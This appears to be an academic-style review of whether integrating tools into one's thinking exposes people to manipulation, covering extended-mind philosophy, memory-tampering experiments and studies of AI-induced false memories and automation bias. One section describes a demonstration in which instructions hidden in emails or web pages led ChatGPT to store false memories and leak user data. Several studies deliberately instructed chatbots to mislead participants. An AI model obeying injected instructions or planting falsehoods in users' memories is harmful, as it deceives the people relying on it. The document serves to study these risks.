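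The extended view can make the first step of that argument look better supported than it is. Under trust and glue, a tool is part of a user's mind only if she seldom checks it. Because this link is true by definition, it doesn't show that making a tool more accessible or more personal causes anyone to check it less. On Heersmink's dimensions, a tool can score highly for access and individualisation even if its user distrusts it. Kim Sterelny objects to the extended view itself, arguing that other people can tamper with external stores of information, which gives users reason to stay on guard.

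The two views disagree about when Otto's belief changes. On the embedded view, it changes when he reads the new address. On the extended view without past endorsement, it changes as soon as the intruder finishes writing, even if Otto never opens the notebook again. If past endorsement is necessary, the intruder has destroyed one belief without yet creating another. Clark and Chalmers raised the question of a tampered notebook and left it open. If someone altered a thousand files that nobody reopened, they might have changed a thousand beliefs or none, depending on which view is right.

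Whether a tool counts as part of someone's mind may also affect how wrong it is to tamper with it. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings can sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. Karina Vold and José Hernández-Orallo conclude that if an AI tool is part of someone's mind, its maker needs that person's informed consent before updating it. Clowes and colleagues find a blanket rule against unapproved changes too strict. If an app that supplies basketball facts has a bug, its users would presumably want the maker to fix it, and leaving them with false beliefs could be just as bad as changing the app without their consent. On either view, it is wrong to trick a man with Alzheimer's disease by altering his notebook.

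It is less clear who is responsible for a tool's errors. Clowes and colleagues imagine Janet, a recruiter who relies heavily on an AI system that turns out to discriminate between candidates. Much of the blame seems to fall on the developer if the system is only a tool, but if it is part of Janet's mind, the biased decisions look like her own. By the same reasoning, the more the assistant became part of the teacher's thinking, the more its errors would count as hers, including any that someone else had planted. A defender of the extended view could still excuse her for the planted errors, since we wouldn't blame Inga for a false memory a surgeon had put in her brain.

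## Whether unchecked trust in a tool makes its user vulnerable

Users save little effort if they check everything in their notes, but if they check nothing, they will believe whatever someone else writes there. In *Externalism, Epistemic Artefacts and The Extended Mind*, the philosopher Sterelny (2004) used this problem to argue, against the extended mind thesis, that our tools stay outside our minds. His reasons also bear on the first two steps of the case that integration exposes people to manipulation, which are that people check an integrated tool less and that they then accept more of what others plant in it.

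### Sterelny's argument

Sterelny's earlier book, *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), is partly about deception among animals. Spurrett recounts one of its examples in *The Extended Cuckoo*. Male fireflies look for the flashes of their own species' females, but females of the genus *Photuris* copy other species' flashes and eat the males that respond. Sterelny calls an environment informationally hostile when competing agents make its signals misleading in this way. Animals that live in groups also have to watch their companions. Parsell's *The cognitive cost of extending an evolutionary mind into the environment* (2005) takes another example from the book, in which a young baboon waits until an adolescent has dug up a tuber, then screams as if attacked. Its mother chases the adolescent away, and the young baboon gets the tuber.

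Diaries, compasses and other tools for thinking also lie where others can interfere with them. Sterelny's argument runs as follows.

1. Other people can reach the tools that a person thinks with.
2. Some of those people would gain by falsifying what the tools tell her.
3. A sensible user therefore checks what she gets from them.
4. If she has to check information, she doesn't endorse it automatically.
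5. A tool can be part of her mind only if she endorses its contents automatically.
6. So a sensible user's tools aren't part of her mind.

Sterelny thinks signals inside the body need less vetting than those from the senses, because the body's parts work together and the signals between them have become clearer over evolution and over a lifetime. Other agents may have tampered with the signals that the senses bring in. Clark illustrates the point with a cat that stops and looks hard before crossing a lawn that seems safe.

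A forgery is less likely to fool the retired teacher if she compares her notes file with other records, but according to this argument, checking also means she has integrated the file less fully into her thinking. If she doesn't check, the file can work like a memory, but anyone who gets into it can change what she believes.

The choice is less stark if integration comes in degrees. The teacher could consult the file all day and still call her doctor about any entry on surgery. Let *p* be the chance that someone has falsified an entry, *d* the chance that a check would reveal this, *L* the loss from believing the false entry and *k* the effort of checking. A check is worthwhile when *pdL* is greater than *k*. Suppose a check takes one minute and exposes half of all forgeries. If believing a false entry about her care would waste ten hours of the teacher's time, she should check such entries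 when more than one in 300 is forged. If a false phone number would waste only two minutes, checking it is never worthwhile.

### Clark's and Parsell's replies

Clark agrees that people check much of what they perceive, but not all of it. In experiments on change blindness, people watching a film often fail to notice a large change while they are attending to something else. Clark thinks this is because they use the visible scene as a memory, looking things up when they need them. Such tricks are rare enough in daily life to make this a good policy. He treats Otto's notebook the same way. It is part of Otto's mind while he trusts it, but stops being so if he notices someone tampering with it and becomes cautious.

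Clark argues that brains can be tampered with too, so the possibility of tampering doesn't make tools a special case. Psychologists can give people false memories, and an alien who could interfere with the connections between brain cells could deceive anyone. Since someone could attack any channel, he thinks a channel's vulnerability matters only if it is greater than normal for its surroundings, and that people's habits of checking are a good guide to whether it is. If Otto doesn't worry about forgers, perhaps his notebook is as secure as it needs to be.

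This argument is fairly convincing for a notebook in a coat pocket, where the risk has been much the same for years. It is less convincing when someone can profit from knowing what people don't check. A forger can target exactly those entries, and forgery becomes more likely as the reward rises, so a habit that was sensible last year may not be sensible now. A company can also suddenly make such a habit unsafe by changing its assistant. Brains can go wrong too, but that doesn't show that they are as easy to corrupt as tools. Parsell, who defends the extended mind, grants that someone is more likely to corrupt his diary than his brain.

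Parsell accepts that people need to guard against deceit, but denies that doing so prevents them from endorsing information automatically. He argues that if guarding takes no attention, a person can be on guard and still endorse what she reads without stopping to examine it.

Parsell suggests that the brain may check for deception in the background. People are bad at testing abstract if–then rules, but they do much better when breaking the rule means cheating someone. Some psychologists infer that the mind has a special module for detecting cheats. Parsell thinks that a single network could produce the same result if it spread all its knowledge across all its connections. Whatever it had learned about cheats would then affect every inference, without a separate process. This explanation depends on the brain being such a network. Even if it is, that shows only that the brain could check for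 deception without extra effort. The checks could still miss false information and leave the person vulnerable.

Background guards also work only when something triggers them. If the assistant tells the teacher which of two unfamiliar drugs is safer, she knows nothing that could contradict the claim. With a human adviser, she might notice a hesitation or suspect a motive. Sperber and colleagues argue that the main problem with what others tell us is their interests and honesty, not their competence. An assistant can word a planted claim as smoothly as a true one, so the wording may not reveal who benefits.

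Users can also save attention by relying on protections built into the tool. Sterelny concedes that a diarist would recognise a stranger's handwriting, and passwords, encryption and automatic backups protect people who never think about them. For stored information, this is Parsell's best reply, because it shows that a file can be hard to tamper with even if its owner never checks its contents. But he overstates it when he says that a password all but removes the possibility of corruption, since a relative or carer may know the password.

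Most of this protection doesn't extend to an answer that an assistant has just written. A password keeps strangers out of the teacher's account, but it doesn't restrain the company that runs the assistant or someone who plants a claim on a web page. A backup could restore what the assistant has stored about her, but a new answer has no handwriting for her to recognise and no earlier version to compare it with.

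Parsell's last reply, which he admits is his most speculative, concerns relying on another person's memory, where he thinks trust may offer protection that a password can't. Checking up on a partner can damage the relationship and make the partner less dependable, and in a good relationship deceit may be less likely than an ordinary lapse of memory. This gives little reason to leave an assistant unchecked, because the teacher can ask a pharmacist for a second opinion without damaging a relationship or making the assistant's next answer worse.

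### Hostile scaffolding

Someone can also design a tool to work against its users. Researchers call things outside the head that support thinking "scaffolding". In *Hostile Scaffolding*, Timms and Spurrett define it without assuming that it helps, as external structure that changes the mental demands of a task. Scaffolding is benign if the change serves the interests of the person doing the task, and hostile if the change harms her interests and serves someone else's.

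Timms and Spurrett call scaffolding that harms its user hostile only if it also benefits someone else who helped bring the harm about. A badly designed calendar that wastes more time than it saves harms its user, but it isn't hostile if nobody benefits. Suppose a woman spends so long arranging her work in an attractive planning app that a competitor beats her to a contract. The app would be hostile only if the competitor had contributed, for example by recommending it in the hope that it would slow her down. Whether scaffolding is hostile also depends on the task. An assistant could help the teacher write to her landlord but work against her when she chooses a care agency.

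Scaffolding ranges by degree from shallow, which supplies a cue, to deep, which does a significant part of the mental work. A jacket hung on the bathroom door to remind its owner to dress smartly is shallow scaffolding. A month planner is deep scaffolding because it lets someone find two free days in a row at a glance, a search that is slow and error-prone if she keeps her appointments on scraps of paper in a bag.

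People can use a false cue to exploit users of shallow scaffolding, much as the *Photuris* firefly does. With deep scaffolding, they can interfere with the work itself. Spurrett imagines a bird that puts a marker in its nest after each feeding trip and stops when there are three. A cuckoo chick could get more food by repeatedly throwing markers out. The bird's senses and brain would work perfectly, but its count would be wrong. In another example, a community that lives by plundering wrecked ships distributes sea charts that are accurate everywhere except near its own rocks. A navigator who plots her course correctly will run aground there, and every safe voyage before that will have given her more reason to trust the chart.

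An assistant that compares two care agencies is deep scaffolding too, because it selects and weighs the facts before the teacher sees them. She could read its answer carefully and still not know what it left out.

Timms and Spurrett take their main real-world example from slot machines. Many gamblers are willing to lose some money for an evening's fun, so losing alone doesn't show that anyone has worked against them. Timms and Spurrett therefore focus on the narrower task of deciding whether to go on playing, where the gambler's interests and the casino's can differ. On early mechanical machines, the player could make this decision with some help from watching the reels, seeing how the symbols were spaced and getting an idea of the odds. If a reel stopped one place short of a win, it really had come close.

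In later electronic machines, a random number generator determines the result, and the reels display it. Virtual reel mapping, which Telnaes patented in 1984, lets the generator draw from many more positions than the reels show. The designer assigns a disproportionate share of these positions to blanks and low-paying symbols.

Suppose each of three reels shows 20 positions, one of them a jackpot symbol. If the reels decided the result fairly, the chance of three jackpot symbols would be 1 in 8,000. If the generator instead picks from 100 numbers for each reel, and only one of them stands for the jackpot symbol, the chance falls to 1 in a million, but the reels look the same. If the designer also assigns ten numbers to each of the two blanks beside the jackpot symbol, the symbol stops one place away from the winning line on 20% of spins instead of 10%, even though it lands on the line on only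 1% instead of 5%.

Telnaes wrote in the patent that it was important for players to perceive better chances than the machine gave them. Several studies have found that near misses keep people playing, though not all researchers accept this. Some machines also let players stop the reels themselves. Doing so doesn't affect the result, but players who use the feature seem to feel that it does, and they play for much longer.

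Casinos also adapt to individual players. Their systems record every bet, how fast a player presses the buttons, when she takes breaks and what she eats and drinks. In 2005 the casino company Harrah's planned to predict each player's "pain point", the level of losses likely to make her stop, and to send a "Luck Ambassador" with vouchers shortly before she reached it. Players disliked the interruptions, so casinos turned to less obtrusive methods, such as adding credits that players could bet but not cash in.

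The patent and the casinos' plans are good evidence that companies deliberately build scaffolding that serves them at their customers' expense. The evidence that trusting the display makes players vulnerable is less direct. Timms and Spurrett report that people become addicted to machine gambling much faster than to other kinds, but this could be because the machines allow faster play or because the people who choose them differ from other gamblers. A direct test would compare players who judge the odds from the reels with similar players who have learned that the reels only display a result.

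### Whether exploitation pays

In 2010 Sterelny argued that people are unlikely to manipulate public tools for thinking. As Timms and Spurrett explain, he thought the danger was mainly in high-stakes, one-to-one dealings, such as someone altering Otto's notebook. Public resources are more reliable because they are shared. Underground maps hang in stations and carriages all over a city, so a forger would have to replace many of them to mislead one passenger.

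Sterelny also doubted that such manipulation would be worth the effort. In a Monty Python sketch, a Hungarian phrase book with false translations leads its users to say things like "My hovercraft is full of eels." Sterelny thought this was funny partly because it is hard to see what the book's author could gain, since he can't know who will use it, when, or with what result.

Timms and Spurrett reply that these protections depend on the setting. A casino controls its whole building, so customers have no second copy to compare with the first. It profits from anyone who keeps playing, so it doesn't need to mislead a particular person. Unlike the phrase book's writer, it can also see how each player responds. Phones give app makers similar control over people who never visit casinos.

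Spurrett turns the reply into a general prediction that people will probably use a method of manipulation if someone can find it and it earns more than it costs. Companies can look for such methods by trying new versions of a product on some of their users, and can pay for the failures out of existing profits. The prediction is about incentives and doesn't establish how common manipulation is. Spurrett acknowledges that regulation can raise the costs. Losing customers who discover the manipulation can also raise them.

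Low costs can make even a weak influence profitable. If an altered answer leads one user in a thousand to make a purchase that earns the manipulator $5, each altered answer is worth half a cent on average. Forging and hanging an underground map would cost more than that, but software might produce the answer for less.

A private, personalised assistant lacks much of the protection that Sterelny describes. The teacher may be the only person who sees a particular answer, so nobody else can spot a mistake in it. Whoever controls the assistant may know what she is about to decide and can find out whether the answer influenced her.

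Privacy can make this worse. Orestis Palermos has proposed that if an outside store of information is part of someone's mind, only that person should have access to it. Clowes and colleagues object that some people might rely in this way on a public resource such as Wikipedia, which stays reliable partly because many people can see and correct its mistakes. The teacher's medical notes do need to be private, but that leaves fewer people who could notice a forgery.

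Sterelny's reasons still partly apply when a company changes an assistant for everyone. If the assistant began giving all its users false information about a drug, then pharmacists, journalists and competitors could ask it the same question and notice. A change that affects only one user, through what the assistant has stored about her, would be much harder for outsiders to find. It would also resemble the altered notebook, which Sterelny did consider dangerous.

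### Whether tampering is an assault

J. Adam Carter and Orestis Palermos asked in 2016 whether compromising someone's computer could be a personal assault. Clowes and colleagues describe them as holding that a device that is part of someone's mind should have the same moral and legal protection as a part of her brain. On this view, deliberately destroying her smartphone could be as abhorrent as deliberately injuring her brain. Someone who holds the embedded view can agree that attacking a person's mind is an assault but deny that the phone is part of her mind.

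Neil Levy's ethical parity principle, from *Neuroethics* (2007), has a strong and a weak version. The strong version holds that because the mind extends into the environment, altering the external things a person uses for thinking is, other things being equal, ethically on a par with altering her brain. The weak version doesn't depend on the mind extending, and treats the two alterations alike only to the extent that the reasons for objecting to one also apply to the other. For example, if secretly altering Otto's brain is wrong because it gives him false beliefs, that reason also counts against altering the notebook he relies on. The risk of bleeding from surgery, however, is a reason against altering only his brain.

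In later work, Carter distinguishes manipulation that gives someone new beliefs from manipulation that removes old ones. An intruder who tears the museum's address out of Otto's notebook only removes a belief. Clowes and colleagues find a blanket ban on unapproved changes too strict, and add that it could reduce privacy by requiring companies to identify and contact their users. The ban also fails if Otto relies on another person's memory instead of a notebook, because that person would need his permission to change her own mind.

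It is also hard to know which devices such a rule should cover. Clowes and colleagues point out that a company storing people's files would have to watch how people used them to find out which files had become part of their minds. Protecting mental privacy would then require more surveillance.

Making protection depend on trust also has the odd result that Otto would lose protection by being careful. If Clark is right, Otto's notebook stops being part of his mind once he discovers a forgery and becomes suspicious. An intruder's first forgery would then be an attack on his mind, but a second forgery a week later would be an attack only on his property.

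On the embedded view, tampering with the notebook is wrong for more familiar reasons. The intruder has interfered with Otto's property, invaded his privacy, deceived him and sent him to the wrong street. Clowes and colleagues expect defenders of this view to say that the law already protects property. Supporters of the extended view may answer that this protection gives too little weight to Otto's autonomy and dignity.

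The embedded view can measure the harm by how much the owner depends on the notebook rather than by its price. Stealing a wheelchair is worse than stealing a bicycle of the same value, because the owner may be unable to leave home without it. We can accept this without believing that the wheelchair is part of her body. Destroying Otto's only notebook is far worse than destroying one that a student hardly uses. If Otto has a complete backup, the loss is much less serious than a brain injury that destroys the same memories, because he can copy the entries into a new notebook.

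## Tampering with memories kept outside the head

Sterelny expected sensible people to check what they had stored outside their heads. Psychologists at the University of Waterloo in Canada tested this by secretly editing people's files. *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation* (Risko, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) reports three experiments that closely resemble the case of the altered notebook.

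### A word added to a list

In the first experiment, 72 students heard lists of about 20 unrelated words, one word every four seconds, and typed each list into a text file. The screen then went dark for 30 seconds while they counted backwards by sevens. When the file came back, they wrote down on paper the words they had heard, consulting the file if they liked, and rated from 0% to 100% how sure they were that each word had been on the original list. The researchers left the file unchanged for the first three lists so that the students could learn to trust it. While the students counted after the fourth list, a researcher added a word to the file, at the top of the list for half of them and in the middle for the others.

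All 72 students wrote down the added word. On average, they were 79% confident that it was genuine when it was in the middle and 46% confident when it was at the top, compared with 89% for the words they had heard. The researchers then told the students that they might have added a word and asked them to pick it out. Only 28% of the middle group and 53% of the top group chose correctly, though guessing would have been right about 5% of the time.

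Some students wrote the word down without believing it. Of the 36 students in the top group, 17 wrote it down but gave it 0% confidence, as did two in the middle group. They may have thought they were supposed to copy whatever was in the file, and there was no penalty for copying it. The figure of 100% therefore overstates how many people the forgery fooled. On the strictest count, students were unaware of the tampering only if they gave the word full confidence, mentioned nothing odd in answer to three open questions, and then picked the wrong word. That describes 19% of the top group and 33% of the middle group, or about a quarter of all the students.

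In the third experiment, 120 students judged the words one at a time with the file in front of them, which removed the temptation to simply copy. Even so, 78% said the added word had been on the list, most of them choosing "definitely". The students accepted 98% of the genuine words. Those who accepted an added word in the middle of the list took about 1.6 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds for a genuine word in the same place, so some may have felt a doubt that they didn't act on. This time, the added word's position made no clear difference.

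### What people remember once the file is gone

In the second experiment, 40 students took a surprise test without the file after the fourth list. They said 60% of the time that the added word had been on that list, compared with 66% for genuine words from the list and 2.5% for new words. In the third experiment, the figures were about 48%, 70% and 4%. Students who had accepted the added word while they had the file were more likely to "remember" it afterwards than those who had not (54% against 26%).

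Risko and colleagues conclude that the forgery had entered the students' own memories. But the students had seen the added word in the file a minute or so earlier, so they were right that they had seen it and wrong only about where it came from. People also make this mistake without any tampering. The students wrongly assigned words from the third list to the fourth 40% of the time in the second experiment and 35% in the third. They made the same mistake with the added word more often, by 20 and 13 percentage points, but neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. There is therefore good evidence that people go on believing a forgery, but weaker evidence that forgeries produce unusually strong false memories. If the retired teacher read a false entry in her notes file, she might still remember it as true after someone restored the file.

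### Whether relying on the file makes people easier to fool

All of these students expected to have their file, so the experiments don't show whether relying on it made them more susceptible. *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation* (Pereira, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) came closer to testing that.

In their first two experiments, the researchers added a word to the fourth list, told participants what they had done, and then added another to a fifth list. The second experiment also included a group they didn't tell. In the third experiment, before participants saw the fourth list, the researchers told half of them that they wouldn't have their file during the test. Everyone still typed the words and then got the file after all, with a word added.

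| Experiment | Comparison | Accepted the added word | Accepted a genuine word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 32 students | Before and after learning of the tampering | 94%, then 72% | 100%, then 100% |
| 2: 80 people online | Before and after learning of the tampering | 78%, then 41% | 93%, then 90% |
| 2: 80 people online | Same two lists, but not told | 65%, then 58% | 94%, then 88% |
| 3: 160 people online | Expected the file, or did not | 66%, or 44% | 94%, or 91% |

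Learning about the tampering clearly helped people, but didn't fully protect them. In the second experiment, participants were told to type only words that had really been on the list. Of those who had just learned that someone had altered their last list, 41% still accepted a forgery in the next one.

The third experiment is the most direct evidence in this literature that offloading itself raises susceptibility. The researchers randomly assigned people to depend on the file or not, and gave both groups the same forgery. The four-group design described earlier would also need groups with clean files, but their results are easy to predict. In Risko's first experiment, students never wrote down the words reserved for insertion unless the researchers had inserted them. The clean groups would therefore have scored close to zero, which puts the extra effect of dependence at about 22 percentage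 points. With 80 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly 15 points either way.

Pereira and colleagues raise another possible explanation, which is that people who had been told they would not have the file became suspicious when it appeared. However, when asked whether someone had added a word, these participants were not significantly more likely to say yes than those who had expected the file (66% against 58%). They were better at identifying the added word (75% against 54%), which fits better with their having learned the list more thoroughly than with suspicion.

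Dependence seems to have made people both worse at telling genuine words from added ones (lower sensitivity) and more lenient in accepting words (a lower criterion). If we treat each group's percentages as one person's scores, sensitivity was about 1.1 among people who expected the file and 1.5 among those who didn't, and the criterion was −0.98 against −0.60. If only leniency had differed, people who didn't expect the file would have accepted about 84% of genuine words, but they accepted 91%. These estimates are rough because each participant judged only one added word and the comparison uses only one genuine word from each.

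Some people were strict from the start. In the second experiment, participants who rejected the word added to the fourth list had accepted only 80% of the genuine words on the first three lists, compared with 93% among those who accepted it. The stricter group's caution protected them from the added word, but it also made them leave out many words they had typed themselves.

### Why people accept the forgery

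Risko and colleagues suggest three reasons why people may miss a false entry in a file. People who expect to have the file make less effort to learn what they put in it, so false and true entries feel much the same. They can also easily excuse not recognising an entry, since they wrote things down so that they could forget them. And files are usually reliable, so the simplest explanation for an unfamiliar entry is that they typed it and forgot.

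In 2011 Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner reported what became known as the Google effect. People typed trivia statements into a computer, and later recalled more of them if they thought the computer would erase them than if they thought it would save them. A large replication project reported in 2018 that it could not reproduce the paper's first experiment, in which hard trivia questions seemed to make people think of computers. The finding about saved information, which is the relevant one here, has held up better.

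*Offloading information to an external store increases false recall* (Lu, Kelly and Risko, 2020) reports the same kind of loss in three experiments with 160 participants in total. People wrote down lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "awake", which all suggest a missing word, "sleep". They expected to have some lists during the test but not others, and the researchers then withheld them all. People recalled 71–78% of the words from lists they had expected to do without, but only 42–48% from lists they had expected to keep. They also wrongly recalled the missing word more often for the lists they had expected to keep (35–40% against 10–21%).

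Lu and colleagues think that people who offload a list remember its general theme but lose the exact words, which they would need to reject "sleep". Nobody planted that word, so this is not manipulation, but it suggests which forgeries would work best. Someone who remembers only the theme of her notes might notice an entry that clashes with it, but would have little chance of spotting one that fits. If the teacher remembers only that her notes concern a heart problem, an extra line about a heart drug will look right to her. Risko's team used lists of unrelated words, so the words they added didn't stand out.

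There is some evidence that trust matters too. Pereira and colleagues cite an experiment by Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone in which saving one list helped people learn the next one, apparently because they could stop thinking about the first. The benefit disappeared when people had seen the saving process fail.

These effects may be larger or smaller outside the laboratory. Participants retrieved the lists less than a minute after typing them, whereas people reopen real notes after months, when they remember less and may find a forgery harder to spot. On the other hand, the lists were meaningless and participants had no stake in them. A woman deciding whether to have an operation would probably remember her decision far better than a student remembers the eleventh word on a list, and would have more reason to question a note that contradicted it. The same Waterloo laboratory ran all of these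 file experiments, so replications elsewhere would help.

Risko and colleagues describe one study with more realistic material. Cochran and colleagues (2016) had people watch a crime and report what they saw, for instance by picking the culprit from a line-up. The researchers later showed them altered versions of their own reports, and some people's accounts then shifted to match. The delays were longer than in the word-list experiments, and the rate of false memories appears to have been lower, although the results are hard to compare.

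### False memories from chatbots and edited pictures

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that a misleading question can change what a witness remembers. Elizabeth Loftus, who did much of that work, has since worked with researchers at the MIT Media Lab to test whether AI can do the same.

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery in a shop. A quarter of them then took a memory test without an interview. The others first answered 25 questions, five of them misleading. One was about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", though the robbers had come on foot. Some people answered on a form, some to a chatbot that only read out the questions, and some to a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 that commented on each answer. The researchers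 had instructed the GPT-4 chatbot to confirm answers that fitted the false details and to tell people who disagreed that the evidence was against them. The table gives the share of the five false details that people in each group accepted.

| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No interview | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

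The false memories lasted for at least a week, which few experiments in this field have checked. The gap between people interviewed by the GPT-4 chatbot and people who had no interview shrank from about 26 points to 16, because those without an interview made more mistakes as time passed. Comparing the two chatbots suggests that the GPT-4 chatbot's comments added about ten points on the first day. Nobody tested a human interviewer who made the same comments, so the experiment can't show that people are more suggestible with an AI.

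The study also doesn't show that dependence on AI makes people more suggestible, because the participants talked for 10 to 20 minutes to a chatbot they had never used before. When Chan and colleagues asked participants about their experience, those less familiar with chatbots had formed more false memories, but so had those more familiar with AI technology in general. How trustworthy people found the AI was not clearly related to how many false details they accepted.

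Photographs are a kind of external memory too, and phones now alter them automatically. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) gave 200 people two minutes to look through 24 pictures. After two minutes of Pac-Man, participants saw the pictures again in one of four versions, then answered questions about the originals. The researchers had chosen 12 of the pictures to edit with AI, for example by removing a soldier's uniform or changing a bride's expression. For those 12, people who saw the originals twice gave wrong answers 19% of the time, compared with 31% for those who saw the edited pictures and 39% for those who saw the edited pictures turned into short AI-generated videos.

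People made these mistakes even though the second set was always labelled "AI-enhanced image". The label didn't identify the changes, and without an unlabelled group, we can't tell whether it helped a little or not at all. The researchers supplied the pictures, so participants had not stored them, relied on them or come to trust them. An experiment that edited people's own holiday photographs would more closely match Otto's notebook.

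*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent experiment with 180 people in which less blatant chatbots slipped small falsehoods into a conversation. This too increased false memories, and it made people less confident about things they remembered correctly. As PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* points out, the researchers tested memory straight away, on an article that had no personal importance to the readers and was their only source.

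People can also lose track of what an assistant contributed without anyone trying to mislead them. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), participants came up with ideas and wrote them out, sometimes with AI and sometimes without, and were later tested on whether they remembered which was which. The 184 people in the final sample, most of whom used AI tools at least several times a week, misremembered some of the sources. A person who mistakes an assistant's suggestion for her own idea has one less reason to check it.

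### When the assistant's memory is altered

An AI assistant with memory saves facts or summaries from past conversations with its user. When the user makes a new request, the software selects the saved items that seem relevant and gives them to the model with the request, so the user doesn't have to repeat them.

Soon after OpenAI gave ChatGPT a long-term memory, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that outsiders could write to it. Digital Scholarship's *Hacker Plants False Memories in ChatGPT to Steal User Data in Perpetuity* describes how untrusted content, such as an email or a blog post, could contain instructions that the model followed as if they came from the user. In his demonstrations, ChatGPT stored false memories that a user was 102 years old and believed the Earth was flat, then used them in later conversations. OpenAI then closed the route that let attackers extract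 a user's data through stored memories, but Rehberger said that untrusted content remained a problem. Products have changed a good deal since then, so this case shows that such tampering is possible but not how easy it is today.

Altering an assistant's stored memory differs from adding a word to someone's file, because the user may never read the altered entry. The teacher can compare "decided for the operation" in her notes with what she remembers. But if someone changes her assistant's stored summary from "prefers to avoid surgery" to "open to surgery", she sees only the answers that follow, which may now include a little more about the benefits of operating. Even if she remembers her decision perfectly, she has nothing to compare it with unless she opens the list of stored entries and reads it. Until she does, the protection that Pereira and colleagues found in learning the material well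 would do little for her.

Even then, she might not recognise a forgery. All three of Risko's reasons for accepting a false entry would apply, and she would not have typed the true entries herself. None of the experiments described here tested how often users notice a false entry in an assistant's memory, or whether the resulting answers change what they believe. A researcher could adapt the Waterloo method to find out, by altering one stored fact about each consenting user and comparing those who rely heavily on the memory with those told to manage without it.

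## Accepting an AI's answers without checking them

When the retired teacher asks her assistant about something she never knew, she can look for other evidence, try to work it out herself, or accept the assistant's answer. Studying how people respond to wrong answers is the most direct way to test the claim that users who check less accept more of what someone has planted.

### Automation bias, complacency and justified trust

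Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of seeking and weighing other information. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among doctors using software that supports clinical decisions. It leads to two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines for clinicians. They make a commission error when they follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and an omission error when they fail to act because the aid didn't prompt them. The teacher makes a commission error if she takes two medicines together because the assistant told her they were safe, although she has read a leaflet that warns against it. She makes an omission error if she misses a pill because the assistant didn't remind her.

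Complacency is a failure to monitor the aid. A teacher who doesn't open the leaflet because the assistant has always been right is complacent, even if the assistant is right again. In a 2010 review of the research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping problems of attention. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people made fewer commission errors when someone held them accountable for their accuracy.

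Trusting an aid can also be reasonable. If the teacher has good grounds for thinking that her assistant knows about drug interactions, and has nothing better to consult, she is right to believe it even when it makes a mistake. To demonstrate automation bias, an experiment therefore has to show both that people accepted a wrong answer and that they had something better available, such as their own judgement, and didn't use it.

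### A reasoning test with an unreliable assistant

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, made that comparison in three preregistered experiments (they published their predictions and planned analyses in advance). Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). Shaw and Nave add AI as a System 3 outside the brain. They call it "cognitive surrender" when a person adopts the AI's output with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave contrasts this with using a calculator, which does one piece of arithmetic while the person still directs the reasoning.

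Participants answered seven questions from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10. In the first experiment, 359 people took the test in a laboratory. A third of them worked alone, and the rest could consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time.

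People with access to the assistant consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. (Shaw rounds the second figure up to "over 80%" in an interview, Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*) People with access answered 71.0% of the questions correctly when the assistant was accurate and 31.5% when it wasn't, compared with 45.8% for people working alone.

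The 79.8% figure overstates how readily participants deferred to the assistant. Its wrong answers were the ones that come to mind first, so some people who followed them would have made the same mistake alone. The fall in accuracy, about 14 percentage points, is a better measure of the harm, but it includes questions on which people never opened the chat. Assuming access to the assistant made no difference on those questions, a wrong answer lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the questions where people asked for help, and a correct one raised it by about 46.

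Access to the assistant also made people more confident. Those with access had an average confidence of 77%, compared with 65% for those working alone, although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence after every question and were about as confident when the assistant was wrong as when it was right.

In the second experiment, half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. In the third, half of the 450 participants could earn 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and they learned immediately whether each answer was right. The table shows how often people followed the assistant once they had consulted it. The last two columns give the sensitivity and criterion measures defined earlier, calculated as if each group's percentages were one person's scores.

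| Condition | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Criterion (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 | −1.14 |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 | −0.76 |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 | −0.52 |
| Experiment 3, no bonus or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 | −1.00 |
| Experiment 3, bonus and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 | −0.81 |

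In the second experiment, people could barely tell the assistant's correct answers from its wrong ones, with or without a time limit. The time limit made people less accurate overall but had no statistically significant effect on how selectively they followed advice.

The bonus and feedback made people much better at telling wrong advice from correct advice, and only slightly more inclined to reject advice overall. They rejected more of the wrong advice without rejecting more of the correct advice. Because Shaw and Nave assigned people to these conditions at random, this is good evidence that people accept fewer false answers when they have more reason and opportunity to check. However, the experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. The feedback also let people discover that the assistant was wrong about half the time, whereas someone who planted only an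 occasional lie would leave far fewer errors for them to notice.

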